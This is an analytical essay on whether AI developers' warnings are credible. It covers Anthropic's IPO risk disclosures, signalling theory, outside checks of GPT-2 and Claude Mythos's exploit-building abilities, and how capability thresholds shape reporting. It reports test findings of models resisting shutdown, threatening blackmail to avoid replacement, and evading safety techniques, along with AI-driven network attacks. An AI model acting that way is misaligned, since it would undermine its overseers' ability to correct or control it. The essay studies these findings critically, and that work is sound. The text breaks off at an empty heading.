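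When Anthropic launched Fable, it acknowledged that it was probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks. That admission later helped the company in its dispute with the government. When the order arrived, Anthropic pointed out that it had "stated this clearly" at the launch, and argued that a narrow bypass was no reason to recall the model. The caveat was true, and an honest company would have included it. But making it did Anthropic little harm, because it applied to every model on the market and named no particular weakness in Fable. Admissions this general deserve little credit for candour, because they could apply to any company.

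### The prospectus

Anthropic's prospectus, the document that describes the company to people who might buy its shares, became public on 26 October 2026, and 93 of its 335 pages covered risks, according to *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026). SpaceX, which also develops AI and had sold shares that June, used 38 of more than 250 pages for risks.

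Anthropic disclosed that its models had tried to resist shutdown in testing and had behaved in ways "resembling blackmail". It told investors that its models had become better at evading some safety techniques, so its ability to measure their alignment might decline. It also warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI accident, as Nolan reported in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon* (2026).

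Investors who buy shares in a public offering can sue if the prospectus left out an important fact, without having to prove that the company meant to mislead them. Investors who stay away because a prospectus was too gloomy have a much harder time suing. In *Blue Chip Stamps v. Manor Drug Stores* (1975), a retailer claimed that a company had deliberately made its prospectus too pessimistic to discourage people from buying. The U.S. Supreme Court held that someone who neither bought nor sold shares can't sue under the main federal rule against securities fraud. So a company that overstates its dangers risks much less in court than one that understates them. A drug company reporting a trial faces roughly the opposite pressure.

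American law also has a safe harbour that protects companies' forecasts if they come with meaningful warnings, but it didn't cover this offering. The U.S. Code's *Application of safe harbor for forward-looking statements* excludes statements made in connection with an initial public offering, and covers only companies that already report to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The law professor Amanda Rose told the SEC that this exclusion keeps managers from making almost any public forecasts when their companies first sell shares.

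Anthropic could still rely on "bespeaks caution", an older judge-made doctrine under which courts don't treat a forecast as misleading if it comes with enough warnings. The Securities Law Blog notes that the doctrine applies to offerings that the safe harbour excludes, and Venable's *Forward-Looking Statements* (2024) adds that private companies can use it too, provided they don't intend to deceive. Lawyers advise clients to make such warnings specific, because boilerplate gives weaker protection. An alarming passage in a prospectus may therefore be included, and written in detail, to protect the company from legal claims.

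State of AI predicted in September that talk of extinction, which had done Anthropic little harm, would start to hurt the company once it had to put it in a legal document. That was partly right. Senator Elizabeth Warren cited the risks when she called for more scrutiny of the sale, and other critics treated the filing as a confession. But leaving the danger out would have been riskier for Anthropic, especially after Hubinger had given his own estimate in public.

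The lawyers also softened the warning. Anthropic wrote that "concerns have been raised", inside and outside the company, that sufficiently advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" without appropriate safeguards. Hubinger had said that he believed this himself, given a probability and added that Anthropic had no plan yet for making superintelligent AI safe. The official sentence says only that some people are worried, which is probably true of every leading AI company, so a reader learns almost nothing from it about Anthropic's models. The statements about what happened in testing are better evidence, because a warning about the future doesn't protect a company that misstates the past. Some of them were already public, though, including the finding about blackmail, which Anthropic had published in 2025.

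Investors weren't put off. Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 each on 19 November and raised a record $81.3 billion, ahead of SpaceX's $75 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The shares closed up 17% at $97.17 on a day when American share indexes hit seven-month lows, Stan reported in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (2026).

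The first-day rise doesn't show that warnings pay. The prospectus had been public for more than three weeks, so any effect it had on buyers was already in the offer price. Since 1980, American shares have risen about as much on their first day of trading, on average, mostly because banks tend to set the offer price low. The price also reflected Anthropic's sales, its growth and everything else investors knew. At most, the rise shows that 93 pages of warnings didn't stop very many people from buying.

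### Warnings in court

Published warnings can also help people who want to stop the companies. On 12 November 2026, a week before Anthropic's shares began trading, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, asking the court to block further development of the most advanced models. According to Claims Journal, an insurance news service, they are suing under California's laws against unfair business practices and cite company leaders' own warnings that the technology could threaten humanity.

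The warnings are the companies' own statements, so a hearsay objection is unlikely to keep them out of evidence, but the companies can still dispute what they prove. Even if the suit fails, it costs money and makes companies' lawyers less likely to approve the next warning. The suit also names several companies, so one leader's candour can become evidence in a case against rivals, which may give those rivals a reason to want the leader to keep quiet.

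### Words and costly acts

An outsider who can't tell whether a company believes its warnings can look at what the company gives up by issuing them. The economist Michael Spence explained the logic in *Job Market Signaling* (1973). Employers can't see directly how able an applicant is, but they can see a degree. If studying is harder for less able people, they will get less education, and a degree will reveal ability even if the course taught nothing useful. The degree has to be harder to get for people who lack the ability it signals, because a sacrifice that everyone would readily make doesn't help employers tell applicants apart.

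Suppose that delaying a model would earn a company a reputation for caution worth $100 million but cost it $150 million in lost sales. A company that doesn't care about the danger won't delay. A company that would pay $80 million to reduce the danger will, because the reputation and the reduced danger are together worth $180 million to it. An observer who sees a delay can then infer that the company cares about the danger. If the delay cost only $60 million, both companies would delay, and the observer couldn't tell them apart.

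Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner applied this idea to AI in *Decoding Intentions* (2023), for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University. Toner was on OpenAI's board at the time. They described four ways in which a signal can be costly:

- A company can tie its hands with a public promise that would be embarrassing to break. When Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei promised to take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its models were safe.
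- It can pay a cost up front that it won't get back. Anthropic moved staff from other teams to double the number working on safeguards in the month before Fable's launch.
- It can take on a cost that it has to keep paying, such as filters that annoy customers every day.
- It can pay a cost now that it may later recover. Anthropic gave the companies testing Mythos $100 million in usage credits, and companies that get used to a product often go on to buy it.

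Imbrie and colleagues thought Anthropic had sent a costly signal by holding back its chatbot Claude until another company released something comparable. Withholding Mythos in April 2026 was a weaker signal. The public had to wait two months for a filtered version, while Apple, Google, Microsoft and other large companies had early access, and Mythos got far more press coverage than other models released that year. Anthropic gave up some sales, but the publicity may have made up for much of that cost.

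On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He said that no incident had prompted the delay, and smaller-scale research continued. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Their estimate doesn't measure Anthropic's costs, but the two are related. If the delay barely slows the company's progress, a company that didn't care about safety could accept it too. The announcement also came eleven days after the share sale, so a fall in the share price could no longer reduce what Anthropic raised.

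Amodei announced a second measure that day that looks more expensive. Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. It had spent heavily to build those models, and its rivals will go on selling theirs. If the pause lasts for months, it will be much better evidence that Anthropic believes its findings about misuse than anything in the prospectus.

Even a large sacrifice is evidence only of what a company believes. Anthropic's refusal to let the Pentagon use its models for every lawful purpose was expensive. In February, President Trump said he had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the resulting court cases were still going on when the company filed its prospectus. The refusal is good evidence that Anthropic meant what it said about surveillance and autonomous weapons, but it is not evidence of how well Mythos can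 hack. A company can sacrifice a great deal over a test result it sincerely believes, and the result can still be wrong.

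## What happened when outsiders checked developers' warnings?

Outsiders can sometimes check a developer's warning by testing the model themselves. Most warnings contain several claims, though, and a check may confirm one and refute another. A company that calls its new model too good at hacking to release is claiming that the model can hack, that it can do so at a certain level, that no other model has the same ability (otherwise withholding this one would achieve little), and that the ability would be dangerous in practice. A single demonstration can show that the ability exists. To judge how strong it is, testers must count failures as well as successes, and to show that no other model has it, they must test the others. The danger in practice also depends on people outside the company, such as attackers and the people defending their targets.

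Outsiders have examined three well-known warnings closely enough to assess these claims separately. OpenAI issued one about GPT-2 in 2019, and Anthropic issued two, about blackmail in 2025 and about Claude Mythos Preview in 2026.

### GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a piece of writing for several paragraphs in a matching style. It published only a small version because it feared that people would use the full model to write fake news, impersonate others online and automate spam and abuse. Some researchers accused the company of seeking publicity. OpenAI called its decision an experiment and acknowledged that others had the means to reproduce the model.

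By August, two recent graduates of Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, had trained and published a model of the same size, using roughly $50,000 worth of cloud computing. Meanwhile, OpenAI released larger versions in stages and published the full model on 5 November 2019.

OpenAI's findings that month were mixed. In a survey by researchers at Cornell University, readers gave the full model's writing a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the next-smaller version, which was already public. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute had found that extremists could adapt the model to produce propaganda. But OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

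GPT-2 could write convincing text, as OpenAI had said, but the full model was barely more convincing than the version already available, and OpenAI's lead over other developers lasted about six months. The release was a weak test of OpenAI's claim that the model was dangerous, because the public had only the smaller versions for most of the nine-month staged release. Machine-written spam and fake articles did become common later, but with far stronger models, so OpenAI was right about the kind of harm and probably wrong that GPT-2 would cause much of it.

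### What Anthropic said about Mythos

Anthropic's warning of April 2026 was much more specific. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reported that, in the company's own tests, Mythos could find previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser and turn them into working attacks. One flaw had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and would have let an attacker crash machines remotely.

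To show how strong this ability was, Anthropic went back to an earlier experiment. Its previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, had found flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine, the part of the browser that runs code from web pages. Opus turned those flaws into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos did so 181 times.

*Mythos and Cybersecurity*, a post on security expert Bruce Schneier's blog, Schneier on Security, overstated this result as "181 usable attacks" on flaws that Mythos had found. Opus had found the flaws, and 181 is the number of successful attempts, many of which may have produced much the same attack.

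Carlini and colleagues also reported thousands of other serious flaws. They could describe very few, because over 99% of what Mythos had found still had no fix, and they acknowledged that this made some of their claims hard to verify. As a partial remedy, they published cryptographic fingerprints of several unpublished findings. Nobody can work out a finding from its fingerprint, but once Anthropic publishes the finding, anyone can check that the two match. A match will prove that Anthropic had the finding in April, but not that the flaw is serious.

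### Does the ability exist?

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, checked this itself. It gave Mythos "capture the flag" challenges, in which a model must break into a system to retrieve hidden text. Mythos succeeded 73% of the time at expert level, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. No model could complete any challenge at that level before April 2025.

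Each challenge tests a narrow skill, so AISI also simulated an attack on a company network. The attacker starts with access to the network and has to complete 32 steps to take it over, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. Mythos finished in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. Opus 4.6, the next best model at the time, averaged 16. Mythos failed a second simulation, based on industrial control systems, but it got stuck in the ordinary office computing part.

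AISI reported in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that a later version of Mythos finished the company network in 6 of 10 attempts and the industrial simulation in 3 of 10. With so few attempts, luck alone would put the later version this far ahead on the company network almost one time in five, even if the two versions were equally good at it. The industrial result is better evidence of improvement, since no model had finished that simulation before.

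AISI relied on Anthropic for access, and because it exists to study AI risks, it has some stake in finding them. But AISI designed the tests and published the model's failures along with its successes.

The flaws themselves are further evidence of what Mythos can do. Anthropic (2026) keeps a public tally of the flaws that Mythos and its other Claude models have found in open-source software, whose code anyone can read. By 2 November, maintainers had fixed 629 of them, and volunteers who maintain free software have little reason to fix something that isn't broken. Although Anthropic compiles the tally, outsiders can look up many of the flaws because it names them and the programs they were in. There is little doubt left that Mythos can find and exploit real flaws.

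### Is it as large as Anthropic said?

Two software projects tried Mythos that spring and formed very different impressions of it. One was curl, a tool for transferring data that runs on billions of phones, cars and servers. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, accepted an offer of access to Mythos but never received it, so someone else ran the scan and sent him the report. He wrote in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, on his blog daniel.haxx.se, that the report listed five "confirmed" security flaws. After several hours' work, curl's security team concluded that three were behaviour already described in curl's documentation, one was an ordinary bug, and one was a real security flaw of low severity. Stenberg decided that the excitement about Mythos was "primarily marketing".

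The other project was Firefox, made by Mozilla. In a single release, Mozilla fixed 271 security flaws that Mythos had found. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* rates 180 of them as high severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low. Mozilla fixed 20 to 30 security bugs a month during 2025 and 423 in April 2026. It also published twelve of the bug reports months earlier than it normally would, so that outsiders could judge their quality.

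Much of the contrast comes from the state of the code. Other AI tools had been scanning curl for most of a year and had prompted between 200 and 300 fixes, so the easier flaws had already been fixed. Stenberg made this point and added that Mythos might do better on other software. Firefox is also far larger and more complicated than curl.

The Firefox figures reflect Mozilla's methods as well as Mythos's ability. Mozilla had built a system that directed many copies of a model at different files, tested each suspected flaw and removed duplicates, and more than 100 people contributed code to the effort. It had already found plenty of flaws this way with Opus 4.6. Anthropic points out that Mozilla found over ten times as many flaws with Mythos as it had with Opus two releases earlier. But Mozilla says its own methods improved dramatically over the same few months, so the tenfold increase reflects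 both a better model and a better way of using it. Mozilla, as quoted in The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos*, also saw no flaw that an elite human researcher couldn't have found, although the flaws were now being found faster.

It isn't clear which project is more typical. Erik Cabetas of Include Security told SecurityWeek (*Claude Mythos Finds Only One Curl Vulnerability*) that several organisations with access to Mythos had reported results like curl's. His account is second-hand, but organisations with unimpressive results have less reason to publish them, so the public examples are probably more impressive than most.

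The most common complaint about the April announcement was that it gave no figure for false alarms. Schneier's blog compared the published examples to a highlight reel. The figure matters because a tool that flagged every line of code would find every flaw but be useless. Anthropic had reported only that its contractors agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of the 198 reports they reviewed.

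Anthropic partly answered the complaint in May. Its *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Mythos had by then rated 6,202 flaws in open-source software as high or critical, and that reviewers, nearly all from outside security firms, had checked 1,752 of these. They judged 90.6% to be real flaws, but only 62.4% to be as severe as Mythos had rated them. The two sets of reviews didn't cover the same flaws, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but the severity ratings look less reliable than they did in April. If the 62.4% held for all 6,202, about 3,900 would be high or critical, which would still support Anthropic's claim to have found thousands of serious flaws.

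Most of the findings remain unchecked. In May, nobody outside Anthropic had reviewed 21,119 of the 23,019 candidates of all severities, as reported in Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked*. By November, security firms had reviewed 6,376 of 37,966 and judged 94.2% of those real. Anthropic sends them the most serious-looking candidates first, so the rate could be lower among the rest, and the firms work for Anthropic. Schneier had objected in June, in Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026), that Anthropic was asking people to trust data it wouldn't release in detail. Anthropic has a good reason to withhold it, since publishing an unfixed flaw helps attackers, but that doesn't help readers check the claims.

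The rate above 90% is much higher than curl's, where one flag in five was right, probably in part because curl had fewer real flaws left to find. Suppose scanning any large program produces four mistaken flags. If the scan can detect 40 real flaws in the program, 91% of the flags will be right, but if it can detect only one, 20% will be right.

Different people also judged the findings behind the two figures. Anthropic counts a finding as valid if the security firm considers the flaw real, even if the project's maintainers would decline to fix it because it involves a threat they don't guard against. Curl's maintainers judged the findings themselves, and some of the behaviour they dismissed as already documented might have passed Anthropic's test. Anthropic calls the number of fixes a more reliable measure than its rate of valid findings.

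### Did any other model have it?

Anthropic was careful about this claim. Carlini and colleagues compared Mythos mainly with Anthropic's own earlier models and expected similar models to follow. But holding a model back makes sense only if people can't easily get the same ability elsewhere, and critics challenged that part of the warning first.

Within days of the announcement, Stanislav Fort reported in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* that he had tested much cheaper models on the flaws Anthropic had showcased. Fort works at AISLE, which sells its own AI system for finding flaws and has an obvious interest in showing that the choice of model matters little. He gave each model only the relevant code and asked whether it was secure. All eight models spotted a 17-year-old flaw in the operating system FreeBSD, including one that costs 11 cents per million tokens (the fragments of text that models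 process). Only one fully worked out the subtler OpenBSD flaw.

Fort acknowledged that finding a flaw in an excerpt is much easier than finding it among thousands of files. A reader then suggested showing the models the repaired version of the FreeBSD code. Six models checked each version three times. They flagged the flawed code every time, but they also flagged the repaired code in 12 of 18 runs. By Bayes' rule, a flag from this group multiplies the odds that the code is flawed by only 1.5. Just one model got both versions right in every run. Fort added this result to the same article even though it weakened his headline, which makes his other figures easier to believe.

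AISLE's follow-up, *System Over Model*, reported that a simple scanner running similarly cheap models had found the FreeBSD flaw without being told where to look. AISLE has published the scanner, so others can test this. The cheap models can therefore do some of the searching too, at least for the easier of the two flaws.

Building an exploit is a different skill, and here the evidence favours Anthropic. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports results from two tests led by university researchers. One of them, ExploitBench, gives a model a known flaw in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, along with the fix, and the model must write a working attack. Mythos gained complete control of the engine for 21 of 41 flaws. No other model in the same setup did so for any flaw, and the only other success, on two flaws, came from a model with its own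 special tools. Anthropic ran the Claude models itself, but a program scored the attacks and the researchers who built the test verified the results.

In the other test, ExploitGym, Mythos built working attacks for 157 of 898 flaws, while Opus 4.6 built them for 15. But one other model, like Mythos, could often attack the core of the Linux operating system.

Other models soon performed similarly to Mythos on other measures too. GPT-5.5, which OpenAI also released in April, finished AISI's 32-step network attack in 3 of 10 attempts, the same number as the first version of Mythos. The security firm XBOW called Mythos "a major advance" and found that it missed 42% fewer flaws than Opus 4.6. But XBOW also found that giving GPT-5.5 more time often worked as well or better for less money, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. By September,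 OpenAI's Astra had built its own attack on a widely used browser.

In April, other models could already find many of the same kinds of flaw as Mythos, especially with good tools. Mythos had a real lead in turning flaws into attacks, but a public rival with comparable abilities arrived within about five months. In May, Cheng and colleagues had predicted that models at this level would be widely available in six to twelve months, so they didn't expect the lead to last.

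### Would it be dangerous in practice?

AISI's tests of Mythos were easier than a real attack. The simulated networks had no defenders watching for intruders and no security software, and the model was not penalized for actions that would have set off alarms. AISI's staff told it to attack the networks and gave it access to them. AISI concluded that Mythos could take over small, poorly protected networks, but said it couldn't tell whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

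Mozilla's account gives some idea of what good defences do. A flaw with a high severity rating usually isn't enough to take over Firefox, because the browser confines each site's code and an attacker needs several flaws in a row to break out. Mozilla bases the rating on the type of crash and assumes that a determined attacker could exploit the flaw, normally without building the attack to check. Mozilla's staff also saw in their logs that Mythos repeatedly tried one route out of the confined area and failed, because Firefox's engineers had closed it months or years earlier. Carlini and colleagues similarly reported that Mythos found a flaw in software that keeps cloud customers' programs apart, but couldn't build a working attack from it.

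The case for danger rests more on how slowly people fix flaws. Of the 5,087 that Anthropic had reported to maintainers by November, at least 4,400 still had no fix that it knew of. Some maintainers had asked it to slow down because they couldn't keep up. An attacker with a similar model could skip well-defended targets if so many others were open. Carlini and colleagues also described engineers with no security training who asked Mythos for an attack in the evening and had one by morning. That anecdote bears directly on who could do harm, but it comes from Anthropic's staff, and the outside tests didn't measure how much Mythos helps a beginner.

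Attackers may not have to wait long for a model without safeguards. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the best models that anyone can download four to seven months behind the best closed ones, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. The open models matched closed ones from before April, so AISI couldn't say whether they would repeat the jump that Mythos and GPT-5.5 had made.

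Harm from Mythos would have been hard to observe, since Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations, which used it to fix their software. Acting on a warning makes it harder to tell whether the warning was right, because an absence of harm could mean either that the danger was exaggerated or that the precaution worked. This problem is smaller for GPT-2, because OpenAI released the full model within the year.

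### The blackmail experiments

A warning about how a model behaves is harder to check than one about hacking. Whether a program has a flaw is a matter of fact, but whether a model "blackmailed" someone depends partly on how one interprets what it wrote.

In May 2025 Anthropic disclosed that Claude Opus 4 had resorted to blackmail in a test. The next month it published a larger study of 16 models, including ones from OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI. The researchers gave each model a job at a fictional company and access to the company's email. In the best-known scenario, the model read that an executive planned to replace it and that he was having an affair. Many of the models threatened to expose him, and models from every developer did something similarly harmful in at least some scenarios. The researchers had deliberately removed most of the harmless options. They said they knew of no such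 case in real use, and they published their code so that others could repeat the experiments.

That July, researchers at AISI led by Christopher Summerfield criticised studies of this kind. They compared the studies to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language, when researchers eager to find it read too much into a few striking exchanges. They said the AI studies relied too much on anecdotes, made too few comparisons with control conditions, and often described a model's output in words that imply human motives. They accepted that the risk deserved study.

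They also raised a possible bias unrelated to sales. A small, close-knit group who already expected advanced AI to be dangerous had written much of this research, and such people may be too quick to see what they fear. Anthropic's safety researchers could therefore exaggerate an alarming result even if it lost the company customers. Readers who consider only the company's interest would miss this bias, just as they would miss honest mistakes.

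The criticism does not refute the basic observation that the models wrote the threats, which anyone with access to the models and the code can reproduce. The meaning of the threats is less certain, because a model that has learned from a great deal of fiction may simply be completing a story with an obvious ending. The rate of threats also depends on the scenario as much as on the model. In Anthropic's own variations, the rate changed a great deal when the researchers altered the instructions, or when the model wrote that it thought the situation was real.

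Anthropic claimed here that its rivals' models showed the same bad behaviour as its own, which makes the finding less of an admission than it first seems. A company that reports bad behaviour only in its own model embarrasses itself, but one that reports it across the industry shares the embarrassment with its competitors. The results for Claude deserve some extra credence because reporting them went against the company's interest, but that reason doesn't apply to the results for other companies' models, which have to rest on the published code.

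### Which claims held up

| Claim | GPT-2 | Mythos Preview | Blackmail |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ability or behaviour exists | Yes | Yes | Yes, in staged scenarios |
| It is as large as the developer suggested | Doubtful | Mostly, though Mythos overrated many flaws | Unclear, because it depends on the scenario |
| No other model has it | False within six months | Roughly true of building attacks, for a few months; false of finding flaws | Not claimed |
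| It is dangerous in practice | No strong evidence by November 2019 | Shown only for weakly defended networks | No known case in real use at the time |

In all three cases, the developer's claim about what its model did held up, but its claim that the model was unique held for months at best. A developer is well placed to know what its own model did, and one success that others can repeat is enough to prove it. It knows much less about its rivals, who may be about to release something similar. A court applying the hearsay exception would ask whether the speaker had first-hand knowledge, which a developer has for only some of its claims. A reader who trusts alarming results more than reassuring ones should give most of the extra trust to claims about what the model did, and much less to claims about how far ahead it is or what effects it would have in the world.

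Three cases are too few to support a much stronger conclusion. Even if only half of all such warnings were true, three picked at random would all hold up one time in eight. Two of the three come from the same company, and a stricter reader might count the blackmail result as unproven.

These warnings are also not a random sample. GPT-2 and Mythos attracted scrutiny because their developers held them back, which is a bolder step than reporting a score in a system card. Claims about uniqueness and danger may therefore be more inflated here than in ordinary alarming results. The selection could also make developers' claims that an ability exists look more reliable than they usually are. Outsiders could check Mythos because software flaws leave evidence that maintainers can examine, and because Anthropic let AISI test the model. A company that doubted its own finding would have had more reason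 to refuse outside testing. Nobody has been able to check warnings about biological weapons as thoroughly, since the decisive experiments are slow and, in the worst cases, too dangerous to run.

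## What do danger thresholds do to what gets reported?

Outsiders rarely examine a finding as closely as they examined Mythos, so most readers rely on the developer's own judgment of whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. The executives who make that judgment already know that if the model has crossed it, the company must pay for safeguards, restrict the model or stop work on it.

### What crossing a threshold costs

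*Challenges in Creating "If-Then Commitments" for Extreme Security* (Painter, 2025) describes how these policies work. A company names an ability that it isn't ready to handle, such as guiding a novice through making a biological weapon, and lists the safeguards it would need. If a model gains the ability before the safeguards are in place, the company halts further development until they are. Painter is policy director at METR, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous abilities and advises companies on these policies. He thinks the policies help safety staff, because executives hire more of them when missing safeguards could delay the next model. But someone at a start-up told him that meeting the security requirements might mean taking all 30 employees off research.

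Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model at the High level needs adequate safeguards before release, and a model at the Critical level needs them during development. Until OpenAI has specified what would be adequate for Critical, the framework requires it to "halt further development". An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, but the chief executive or a delegate appoints its members and makes the final decision, which the board can reverse. Changes to the framework go through the same process, so the executive who decides whether a model has crossed a threshold can also change the threshold.

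According to ConductAtlas, Google DeepMind won't release a model broadly until an internal governance body has approved a "safety case", a documented argument that the risk is acceptable. In April 2026 the company added "tracked capability levels" below its critical capability levels. These trigger assessment and safeguards once a risk becomes significant, according to the newsletter article *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*.

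Anthropic's policy has changed the most. The first version, from 2023, committed the company to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place in time, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI. The third version, from February 2026, lists the safeguards that the whole industry should adopt at each threshold and, separately, those that Anthropic itself plans. Anthropic attributed the change to a collective action problem, in which the total risk depends on several developers and no single company can keep it low. Under the version in force in May 2025, the chief executive and a designated officer decided whether a model had crossed a threshold. The board approved changes to the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects some of the company's directors.

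Each company wrote its own thresholds and can rewrite them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve companies whose policies explain how to update them, but only eight whose policies say when to halt development.

OpenAI's experience with Astra gives an idea of how much an alarming result can burden a developer. After announcing on 7 August 2026 that it could not rule out the Critical level, OpenAI began monitoring every use of Astra with tools. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored. Eleven days after the announcement, many Astra jobs were still waiting for staff to move them to more secure systems. OpenAI had also stopped one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks, and its largest planned run was still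 on hold. Those pauses were partly a response to a security incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI also acknowledged that its limits on Astra would block some customers' legitimate security work, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

### How the cost moves the bar

A company facing that bill doesn't have to hide anything. It can just ask for stronger evidence before it calls a model dangerous.

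Suppose a test gives every model a score, and that out of 1,000 models, 200 are dangerous and 800 are safe. Dangerous models average 2 and safe ones average 0, but scores in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, so the groups overlap. The developer publishes an alarm if a model scores above a certain threshold and a reassurance if it scores below, and keeps the score private.

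| Alarm bar | Dangerous models that raise an alarm | Safe models that raise an alarm | Chance of danger after an alarm | Chance of danger after a reassurance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (caution lowers it) | 195 | 400 | 33% | 1% |
| 1 (halfway between the averages) | 168 | 127 | 57% | 4.5% |
| 2 (cost raises it) | 100 | 18 | 85% | 11% |

Raising the threshold from 1 to 2 turns alarms into reassurances for the 177 models that score in between, of which 68, or 39%, are dangerous. Before the change, 57% of all alarms were correct, so removing this less accurate group makes the remaining alarms more reliable. But reassurances become much less reliable, because only 4.5% of them were wrong before these models were added.

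Lowering the bar from 1 to 0 triggers alarms for another 300 models, only 27 of which are dangerous. An alarm is then weak evidence of danger, but a reassurance is very strong evidence of safety, because almost every dangerous model scores above 0.

Raising the danger threshold from 1 to 2 removes 86% of the false alarms and 41% of the true ones, even if nobody at the company tries to tell them apart. This is another reason a developer would report a smaller share of its false alarms than of its true ones.

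Where the company sets the bar depends on what safeguards would cost it, *C*, and how much they would save it if the model is dangerous, *H*. Reporting a crossing is worthwhile for the company when the chance of danger exceeds *C*/*H*. In this example, a score of *x* multiplies the odds of danger by e^(2*x* − 2), so a score of 0 lowers the chance to 3%, a score of 1 leaves it at 20%, and a score of 2 raises it to 65%. The company should therefore set the bar at 1 if safeguards cost a fifth of the potential loss, and at 2 if they cost about two-thirds of it. *H* includes only the company's own losses. Other people would bear most of the harm from an engineered epidemic, so a company that considered only its own losses would set the bar higher than the public would want.

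When crossing a threshold obliges a company to do less, its reassurances should therefore be more believable. If Anthropic's 2026 policy requires less of the company than its old promise to pause did, Anthropic has less reason to avoid reporting that a model has crossed a threshold. But such a report also leads to less protection than before.

The percentages in the table are correct only for a reader who knows where the threshold is. Someone who thinks it is at 1 when it is at 2 will take a reassurance to mean a 4.5% chance of danger instead of 11%. Publishing the score would fix this. A score of 1.5 leads to an alarm if the threshold is 1 and a reassurance if it is 2, but it means a 40% chance of danger in both cases. Real scores are harder to convert to probabilities, because nobody has a set of models known to be dangerous for calibrating the tests.

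### Safeguards without proof of danger

A developer can also set two bars. Suppose it reports that a model is below the threshold if it scores under 0, above the threshold if it scores over 2, and that it "cannot rule out" danger for anything in between. A model reported as below the threshold then has a 1% chance of being dangerous, and one reported as above it has an 85% chance. The middle verdict applies to 477 models in 1,000 and leaves the chance of danger at the initial 20%, because scores between 0 and 2 are equally common among safe and dangerous models. It is therefore a large mistake to read "cannot rule out" as an admission of danger.

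Claude Opus 4 got such a verdict in May 2025, partly because of how Anthropic had written its rules. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* then allowed it to release a model that either was "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds or had passed one and had the next tier of safeguards, ASL-3. Opus 4 didn't clearly fit either description, so Anthropic applied ASL-3. A rule that demands extra safeguards whenever a company can't show that a model is safe sets a low threshold for raising an alarm. The alarm about Opus 4 was weak evidence of danger, but the rule makes Anthropic's earlier reassurances about weaker models more credible.

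In July 2025, ChatGPT agent became the first of many models that OpenAI treated as High for biology. By February 2026, this was OpenAI's practice for the whole GPT-5 series, according to its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026). GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, got the label even though it scored below the experts at finding errors in published lab protocols. It did outscore the typical expert on virology. If every new model gets the same label, readers can't use it to tell which models are more dangerous.

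A precautionary verdict is also less of a burden once the safeguards exist. In June 2025, a month before the verdict on ChatGPT agent, OpenAI described how it was strengthening its biology safeguards. After that, treating another model as High meant reusing most of them. This is sensible planning, and under OpenAI's framework staff are supposed to start on safeguards before a formal verdict. But it means a precautionary verdict burdens the company most when it comes before the safeguards are ready, as the August announcement about Astra did.

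OpenAI similarly treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High for hacking in February 2026 because the company could not rule that level out. It was the first OpenAI model to reach the company's bar on all three of its hacking tests, and it completed 12 of 15 simulated network attacks, compared with 8 for its predecessor. OpenAI considers passing all three tests necessary but not sufficient for the High level, but a pass can still raise a reader's estimate of the danger. If every dangerous model and a quarter of safe ones passed all three tests, a pass would raise a 20% chance of danger to 50%. However, the model solved none of the multi-stage hacking challenges in a separate set from the security firm Irregular.

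Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called GPT-5.3-Codex "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity" (Fortune, 2026). He left out the uncertainty in the system card, which says OpenAI doesn't have "definitive evidence" of this.

gentic.news reports that Anthropic judged Claude Mythos 5 to be below its threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons but added safeguards for that threshold anyway. The article argues that relying on thresholds biases companies towards reporting "not crossed", and that intermediate warning levels would help. Google DeepMind's tracked levels are an attempt to provide them. Anthropic's safeguards suggest that it was less sure than its verdict implied, which someone who read only the verdict would miss.

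### Rewriting the threshold

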